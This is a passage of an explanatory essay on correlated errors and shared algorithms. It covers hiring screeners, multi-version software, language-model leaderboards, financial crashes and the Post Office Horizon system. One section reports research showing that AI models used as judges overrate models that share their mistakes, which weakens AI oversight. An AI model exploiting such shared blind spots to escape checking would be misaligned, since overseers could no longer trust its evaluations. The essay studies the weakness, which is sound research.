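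Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as similar to hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This fits a bank that lends all it can, since the money it refuses one customer goes to another, but a bank with money to spare makes one fewer loan when it refuses someone. Lenders may also be able to raise more money over time if they find more sound borrowers, so the reply applies only partly to loans.

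It hardly applies to a benefit that everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to, because a wrong refusal doesn't pass the money to another claimant unless the scheme has a fixed budget or a waiting list. A claimant may also have no other office to apply to. In that case, sharing an algorithm matters most when several schemes, such as those for rent, food and childcare, rely on the same one, so that one mistake about a family's income makes it lose all three benefits.

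Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. Medical diagnosis looks like another case their reply would not cover. If two doctors use the same diagnostic software, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, and no other patient gets a better diagnosis as a result.

**Evidence from hiring software.** The early stages of hiring can also work without a fixed number of places, because a screening algorithm can pass every applicant who meets its threshold. The best evidence on this comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering almost 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

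Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client's vacancy, pymetrics trained a model on games played by at least fifty people already in that kind of job, and recommended any applicant the model scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to pass than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more people rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation. Researchers call this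 pattern *outcome homogenization*, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.

The games may explain part of the pattern. An applicant could play them only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused her results for any application in that time. Somebody who played badly once could therefore have those results used in every application for most of a year. In their reply about long-term unemployment, Hedden and Raghavan assume that such slow updating does not happen.

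Even a good algorithm would repeatedly reject people who were unsuited to all the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, rejections by every firm were about as common as chance predicts. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which gave the firms little reason to agree on whom to reject. The contrast with pymetrics would therefore be smaller if real applicants had applied to firms with separate systems.

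Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every kind of job. When simulated applicants applied only for positions related to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

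The pymetrics study did not observe who got the jobs. If the employers filled as many posts as they would have with other software, Hedden and Raghavan's point about the total still holds. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that getting past a screening algorithm is worth much to someone who isn't hired. Creel, who co-wrote the study, places more value on having a person consider the application.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm, which can be tested with the same records. Pymetrics researchers had earlier pooled all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that, for 10.6 per cent of those they tested, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-favoured group,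 by a statistically significant margin. One vendor's records made this check possible, but the pooled figures had hidden the problem, and outsiders could look for it only because pymetrics gave them the data.

### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about lost information more seriously than the one about exclusion. They agree that separate algorithms choose better people than a shared one that is only about as good as each of them. But they think the models exaggerate the difference, because real recruiters and algorithms don't make independent mistakes. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and the errors of a hundred managers with that bias will not cancel out.

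Hedden and Raghavan add that firms can abandon a shared algorithm when they would gain from a second opinion. A firm that finds good people its rivals' algorithm overlooks has an advantage over those rivals. They also cite a proof that, if firms choose freely among ranking methods, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach, and they call the harm modest on this basis. A factor of two would be a very large loss in practice, although they say the loss is usually much smaller outside contrived cases.

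Sharing an algorithm can also prevent firms from discovering their mistakes. If a platform gives a good candidate a low score and nobody hires her, nobody finds out that the score was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm. They simulated a market with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which firms saw how well each hire performed and revised their opinions. Firms that began with separate information made better hires than firms that began with the same information, and produced better evidence about who the best candidates were. Real platforms reduce the problem by showing some lower-ranked results to see how they do.

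Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is to combine the separate algorithms into one. If 25 firms each score a candidate with independent errors whose typical size is 0.5, the average of their scores has a typical error of 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1. Every firm could then use that average. A market of separate firms makes poorer use of the same information, because its outcome depends only on each candidate's best score. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The combined algorithm also produced the best hires in the simulation where firms learned from experience.

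They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system. Combining the opinions of every firm's recruiters would require continuing to ask them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. One firm may set a personality test while another looks at social media, and a central vendor might not find it worth paying for both. The vendor could more cheaply average several models of its own, but if it trained them all on the same data, averaging would not remove the mistakes they share. Even a successful combination would be a single system, so if it went down, every firm using it would lose its rankings at once.

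## How often different AI models make the same mistake

Averaging several models, or using one to check another, helps only if their mistakes differ. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to achieve this in ordinary software by having different people write the same program separately. This method, N-version programming, runs every version on each input and takes the majority's answer. Its supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently, so two would hardly ever fail on the same input. Airbus had already applied the idea, with two programs, to the wing flaps of its A310 airliner.

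### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine university students in Virginia and eighteen in California worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of an older, thoroughly tested program.

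Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, that would have happened on only about 126 inputs, give or take a dozen, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of them. If those two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

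Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults turned up at both universities. Some students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry. Three points on a straight line form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. But programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

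Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied one small problem, and they did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli objected more generally to assuming independence. They argued that software on which lives depend must fail so rarely that no practical experiment could establish whether two versions fail independently.

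### Measuring shared mistakes

Two AI models have *correlated errors* if they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Researchers mostly look for such errors in multiple-choice tests, where they can check whether two models chose the same wrong answer. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent.

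The simplest remedy is to count only the questions that both models got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 such questions right, as follows:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only one right | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 |

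The two models give the same wrong answer on six of the ten questions they both get wrong, or 60 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Independent models of the same accuracy would both be wrong on only four of the 100 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes account of both. It compares the models' agreement on all questions with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

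Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For the two models in the example:

- Observed agreement: 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76
- Expected agreement: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.653
- Similarity: (0.76 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.31

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score near 1 means they almost always agree. If the same two models had both been wrong on only five questions, and had given the same answer to three of them, they would still agree 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, but their similarity would be only 0.08.

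The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model puts 51 per cent on option A and the other puts 51 per cent on option B, they choose different answers but hardly disagree. Observed agreement is then the chance that two answers, one drawn at random from each model's probabilities, would match, averaged over all the questions.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced the idea of outcome homogenization and proposed a way to measure it in decisions about people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound borrowers, and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of sound borrowers would get no loan from either. If the true figure is 4 per cent, the ratio is 4.

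### Comparisons of hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
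| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than would be expected at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more than others, but on Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more. Other things being equal, a pair's agreement rose by about 2 percentage points if the models shared a developer, and by about 13 if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

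A brand name can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Goel and colleagues examined 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher similarity scores. This supports the finding of Kim and colleagues, but both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent.

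Models' errors can become more strongly correlated without the models sharing more mistakes. For example, two independent models that each get 40 per cent of four-option questions wrong will give the same wrong answer to about 5 per cent of them (0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓). That is about the same share as for two models that each get only 5 per cent wrong but always make the same mistakes. As models improve, they may therefore share fewer mistakes, even as a second model becomes less useful for catching the mistakes the first still makes.

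Shared mistakes matter most when companies use one model to mark another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that, after adjusting for accuracy, each gave higher marks to models similar to itself.

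More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the most capable models used as judges made fewer mistakes on one test than freely downloadable models, but shared more of them. The errors of top judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among several versions of Google's Gemini. Using judges from different companies therefore made their errors almost no more independent. The top models and the downloadable ones shared fewer errors with each other than within their own groups, so a weaker model may sometimes catch a mistake that a stronger one would repeat, though it would also raise more false alarms.

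Correlated errors also weaken voting. If fifteen models were each right 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among fifteen models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not identify which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

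### Why models agree when they are wrong

**Tempting wrong answers.** Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. If people have to choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, most of those who get it wrong will say Sydney, even if they had different teachers. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues calculated chance agreement as if all wrong answers were equally attractive, so their figures probably exaggerate how much the models themselves have in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

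Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove this effect. They gave ten tests to 38 models, five times each. They set the chance level for each pair by measuring how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answer as each other to each question. Shared error remained above chance, but not by much. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. They judged similarity by how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together.

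Their correction could remove too little or too much. It allows for tempting answers but not for questions that are hard for nearly every model, which also make models fail together. If all 38 models had learned the same falsehood from the internet, the correction would treat it as a tempting answer and remove it, even though the researchers wanted to find shared mistakes of this kind.

Faults in the tests can add to the measured agreement between models' errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question to which four models all gave the same "wrong" answer, possibly because the answer key was mistaken. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that some of the apparent pattern in models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. Two models that choose B whenever they are unsure will make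 many of the same errors, even if they have no mistaken beliefs in common.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained simple models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone was employed or had health insurance. In one arrangement all the models learned from data on the same people, and in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often, even though they were no less accurate. The difference shrank as the samples grew, presumably because very large samples of one population are much alike.

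Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. On a task with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on those photographs had more failures in common than models built on a shared foundation model, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected. This may be because the foundation model had already learned from a much larger collection of images, which kept the models built on it from picking up the oddities of the smaller one. In tests with text, the results mostly matched their expectations. Models built by training only a final layer on top of the unchanged foundation model shared more failures than models built by adjusting all of it.

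Toups, Bommasani and colleagues then studied commercial services that classify images, speech and text, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They found that every available service misclassified some of the same cases, and that improving an individual service rarely made these shared errors less common. Their study is closer to ordinary use than a laboratory comparison, but the companies did not disclose all their training data, so the researchers could not determine how many of the shared errors came from shared data.

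**Similar training methods.** Developers train most language models in similar ways, first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests the second stage contributes to the similarity. They also looked at models with a different internal design and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make errors more varied. These findings are only clues, because models that differ in one respect usually differ in several others. Isolating the cause would require training large models that differ only in their data or only in their method, which would be very expensive.

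### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions avoid some of the problems of multiple-choice tests, because events eventually settle the answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. According to Spiro, earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

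Those correlations are less alarming than they sound. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If two models made random, unrelated forecasts averaging 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would still be about 0.96. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions, measured in the same way.

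All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' biases. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before November with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that people had closed about 2 per cent of the gap between their earlier forecasts and the models', an amount indistinguishable from zero.

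This result is weak evidence about whether people are absorbing such biases now. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and February 2023 was very early in the public use of chatbots, before the three models in the study existed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to AI.

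Influence may have run mainly from people to models. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to be too confident about the same topics as the models. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. This is consistent with models having learned people's biases from their writing, but the comparison covers only five topics. The resemblance disappeared in later questions, but there were only 60 of them, so that could easily be chance.

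### From test questions to decisions about people

Kim and colleagues tested something closer to real decisions by asking 20 models to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They treated their own ratings of 450 of these pairings as correct and found a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors. This measure has a weakness similar to Spiro's, because if a human rater was too harsh on one résumé, all 20 models would seem to make the same mistake about it.

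They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75 per cent would get none. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 per cent got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though much less than independent rankings would have. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuited to the job.

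The pymetrics records come from real applications, but they only show what happens when employers share a vendor. They don't show what happens when employers buy from competing vendors. Bommasani and colleagues report that 42 pymetrics models each screened applicants for more than one company, so someone rejected by one of those models at one company would also fail at the others that used it. The records also predate today's language models.

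Test scores are hard to translate into decisions, partly because researchers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, whereas many real applications are easy to judge. Employers also give a model their own instructions and documents, and they can set different pass marks, as banks that buy the same credit score can. Tieman and Markou therefore suggest comparing complete systems, including their instructions, tools and memory, not just the models.

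Leaderboard averages also give every pair of models equal weight, including pairs that hardly anyone uses. The pairs that matter most are those among the few popular models that competing firms rely on. If these models are among the more accurate ones, their errors are probably more correlated than the leaderboard average.

Firms' records could show how often the same people are rejected everywhere, if researchers could match applicants across firms. The records would be less useful for finding shared mistakes, because a lender that refuses someone a loan usually doesn't learn whether they would have repaid it.

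## Markets in which many participants follow similar algorithms

In a financial market, a large trade moves the price, and many trading programs react to the price. When these programs sell because a share has fallen, they make it fall further and set off more selling. By contrast, when two lenders use the same faulty credit score, one lender's refusal does little to change the data that the other sees.

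### A rule that sells after a fall

Suppose ten funds each own a large block of the same share, which trades at £100. Each fund has a program that sells its whole block as soon as the price falls to £95, and each sale lowers the price by £2. No fund sells if bad news lowers the price to £96, but if it lowers the price to £95, all ten sell and the price falls by another £20, to £75.

The funds sell one after another at £95, £93 and so on down to £77, for an average of £86. If the price then returns to £95, they have lost an average of £9 a share by trying to protect themselves. A fund that was the only one using the rule would have sold at £95 and avoided that loss.

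Different trigger prices help only if they are far enough apart. If the funds sell at £95, £92, £89 and so on, the first sale lowers the price to £93 and the selling stops. If they sell at £95, £94, £93 and so on, the first sale triggers two more, and eventually all ten funds sell.

The example leaves out buyers. In a real market, people who think the share has become cheap will usually buy it and end the fall. The danger is greatest when these buyers are slow, short of money or afraid that the selling will continue.

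### October 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which followed a similar rule. A computer model calculated how to split a fund's money between shares and cash at each level of the market, so the fund sold more as prices fell. Most firms running these programs sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.

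The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 31 per cent between the close of trading on 13 October 1987 and the close on 19 October, and by 22.6 per cent on the last day alone. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, traced the first losses to a bad trade figure and a proposed tax change that made takeovers less attractive. These losses triggered sales by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back. Other traders expected the insurers to sell more and tried to sell before them, which lowered prices and triggered the insurers' programs again.

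The selling spread from futures to shares through arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrage traders bought the futures and sold the shares. After midday on 19 October, they could no longer use the stock exchange's automated order system effectively for this, and prices in the two markets diverged. Around noon the next day, the Dow was just above 1,700, while futures prices implied a level near 1,400.

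On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Only 3 per cent of American shares changed hands during the four-day fall, but the lower prices applied to all shares, so their total value fell by about $1 trillion.

The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that a fund could always find buyers. Pension funds had bought more shares during the preceding boom because they expected portfolio insurance to let them sell in time. Any one fund probably could have done so, but they could not all sell at once, so portfolio insurance became less reliable as more funds adopted it.

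The Dow regained more than half of Monday's loss in the next two days, but did not return to its 1987 peak until August 1989.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash the programs caused. An inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most index futures traded, argued in its *Final Report* (1988) that trading delays and late reporting of prices helped distort the relation between futures and shares. The exchange had an interest in defending futures, but share prices also fell steeply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare, and in October 1929 the Dow lost 23 per cent in two days without any computers. Portfolio insurance probably made the 1987 crash deeper and faster, but the market might well have fallen a long way without it.

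### August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 had bought similar shares because of their models, though they had no common rule for selling. They were mostly "market-neutral" hedge funds, which buy shares that a model predicts will do well and "short" an equal value of shares that it predicts will do badly. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it, in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Because the two holdings are equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference to the fund.

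Between 7 and 9 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered record losses. Newspapers reported losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month so far, although the market as a whole had barely moved on 7 and 8 August. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that his bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Such moves should practically never happen, so the models behind that figure had badly underestimated the risk.

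*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large fund had needed to raise cash or reduce its risk quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages. It would have sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had shorted. This would have lowered the price of shares that similar funds owned and raised the price of shares they had shorted. As those funds lost money, they reduced their own positions in the same way and moved prices further.

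Borrowing made the losses much larger. Suppose a fund holds £4 of shares and £4 of short positions for every £1 of its investors' money. If the shares it owns fall by 3 per cent and the ones it has shorted rise by 3 per cent, an index containing both groups might not move, but the fund loses (4 × 0.03) + (4 × 0.03) = £0.24, almost a quarter of its investors' money.

Prices recovered much of their losses on Friday 10 August, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound. Khandani and Lo took the quick recovery as a sign that the losses arose because too many funds had chosen the same shares, not because their models had suddenly become bad at choosing them.

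In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades. They found signs that funds had begun closing positions in July, with a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which earns money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. The strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after. They concluded that some of the firms that normally trade this way had pulled back starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for everyone else. The journal version, Khandani and Lo (2011), reaches the same conclusions.

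This explanation fits the evidence well, but Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records and called it tentative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even those people might have known only part of it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, and it ended the day down 3.2 per cent.

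The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, put much of the blame on one large order. A mutual fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought some of these contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, even though much of that volume came from the same few firms trading with one another.

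The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise soon afterwards.

The exchange's operator disputed the regulators' emphasis on one order. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had misled other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but it remains unclear how much he contributed to the crash. Researchers led by Andrei Kirilenko found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that they did not start the crash, though they may have made it worse.

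### What officials fear from AI

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* to advise the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They worry that firms relying on a few AI models will take similar positions and react similarly to bad news. They rank eleven features of current AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or worse, roughly in order of importance. The uniformity of models comes third, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of suppliers.

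Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon recovered and few institutions were affected. They worry that AI could make other parts of the financial system react as fast as high-frequency traders do. They also point out that uniformity is not new, since financial analysts learn the same theories from the same textbooks and four suppliers hold more than half the market for risk-management software.

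Other officials have issued similar warnings. According to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile. Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability* reports that Canadian securities regulators fear that heavy reliance on a few models could make it harder to trade without moving prices. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that wide use of AI could make markets more correlated. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also identified correlated trading as a risk.

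These warnings are not independent. Cecchetti and colleagues, for instance, drew partly on Barr and the Financial Stability Board for their list of risks, which they call speculative, and they do not estimate how large any of the risks is. There is little sign yet that language models control much trading. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the EU's markets regulator, which found that asset managers mainly use AI to support human decisions. Few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey let AI agents make trades.

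### Language models as traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow the crowd more than people do. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models: two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

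The asset starts at a price of 50. If there has been news about it, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each informed trader then receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who herds follows the majority of earlier traders, whatever the private signal.

In one version of the experiment, the market-maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news. The price therefore moves too little after each trade, and a trader can sometimes profit by copying the others. Hansen and Lee (2026) give updated results for this version:

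| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Models with guidance on making the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models avoided herding mainly because they ignored useful information. In one round, four of the earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude calculated from a bad signal alone that the asset was worth 30, and decided to sell. If it had also considered the other traders' purchases, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought.

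When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on how to decide optimally, the models herded in 47 per cent of their decisions, far more often than the professionals had. Their average expected profit was also about four times as high. A firm that uses AI to trade would presumably give similar guidance to earn that profit, so the 47 per cent figure may be a better clue to future behaviour than the figure of zero. Herding of this kind can help prices reflect what traders know, but it can also make prices move faster and overshoot.

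The experiment does not test the danger that most directly worries Cecchetti and colleagues, that many copies of a model will react to the same information in the same way. Each trader received a separate signal, so models that followed their signals often made different trades. In a real market, thousands of copies of a model might read the same news. In this version of the experiment, three of the four models followed their signal in every decision, so all their copies would have made the same trade if given the same signal, while the professionals would have varied more. Hansen and Lee say they were studying herding, not the effects of sharing a model.

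Hansen and Lee did find one odd weakness that copies of a model might share. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals in 99 per cent of decisions. When the colours were swapped, this fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good.

### A market that pushes back

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market to study what happens after many models make the same choice. Fifty shippers each had one load to send every day for thirty days. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ranked three of twenty haulage companies for each shipper, and the load went to the first of the three with room. Companies that turned work away raised their prices.

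When OpenAI's model was choosing, the most popular company received between 14 and 37 of the fifty first choices on the first day, depending on which companies were on offer. The top three together received 79 per cent on average. When Ezaki and colleagues gave models from all three developers the same set of companies, the models all chose the same company most often.

The agreement did not last. By the end of the month the top three companies' share had fallen to about 42 per cent, still above the 18 per cent that random choice would have produced. The favourite could not carry everyone's loads, so many shippers ended up with their second or third choice, and its rising price then put others off. In further runs where prices changed more slowly, shippers took longer to spread out, but they still did. During this adjustment, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units and the shippers'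 gains from trade halved.

The outcome also varied a good deal between simulated markets. In some, the top three companies still had more than 60 per cent of first choices at the end. Using a mixture of models from the three developers made no clear difference, though five runs were too few to rule out a modest one. But showing shippers how much room each company had left cut the top three's final share from 46 to 29 per cent and doubled the shippers' gains.

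Ezaki and colleagues gave all fifty shippers nearly identical instructions, so they regard the agreement on the first day as an upper limit. Real firms would write their own instructions and have their own contracts. On the other hand, the haulage companies in the simulation followed a fixed pricing formula, whereas real ones might learn which offers the models tend to choose and tailor their own to match.

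The freight result is only partly reassuring about financial markets. When everyone chooses the same haulage company, it fills up and becomes more expensive, so customers switch to others. In a financial market, heavy selling lowers a share's price, which attracts buyers but also triggers any program that sells after a fall. The freight simulation included nothing like those programs, so it cannot show whether buying would outweigh selling in a crash.

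## Official systems whose errors reached thousands of people

Investors can end a fall in share prices by buying shares they think are cheap, but correcting a false debt notice offers no similar profit. The office that sent the notice expects the money, and it may hold the only records that could show the mistake.

A central system can do a great deal of harm without breaking down. It applies the same rule, or the same fault, to everyone it covers. Officials assume that its results are correct, because nearly all of them are. Anyone it wrongly accuses has to prove the mistake, usually without being able to examine the system. Because people complain one at a time, each complaint looks like an isolated case or an excuse.

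Even when software is almost always right, most of the people it flags can be innocent. An imaginary chain of 12,000 shops that each close their accounts once a month would produce 144,000 sets of accounts a year. If the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one set out of 10,000, about 14 honest shopkeepers a year will appear to have stolen money. If six others really are thieves, 14 of the 20 suspects are innocent. The chain can truthfully tell a court that 99.99 per cent of its accounts are correct, but the court needs to know what share of the shortfalls are real.

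### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began introducing an accounting system called Horizon across its branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran it. The Post Office told subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, that they had to replace any money missing from their branch accounts.

Some of the shortfalls reported by the Post Office's Horizon system were not real. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a worker recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, saw that the screen had not moved on, and pressed Enter again. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Horizon had other faults too, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

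For most of the time Horizon was in use, subpostmasters could not record on the system that they disputed a shortfall. They could pay it, agree to owe it, or sign accounts they knew were wrong. Signing false accounts is a crime, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to it so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem.

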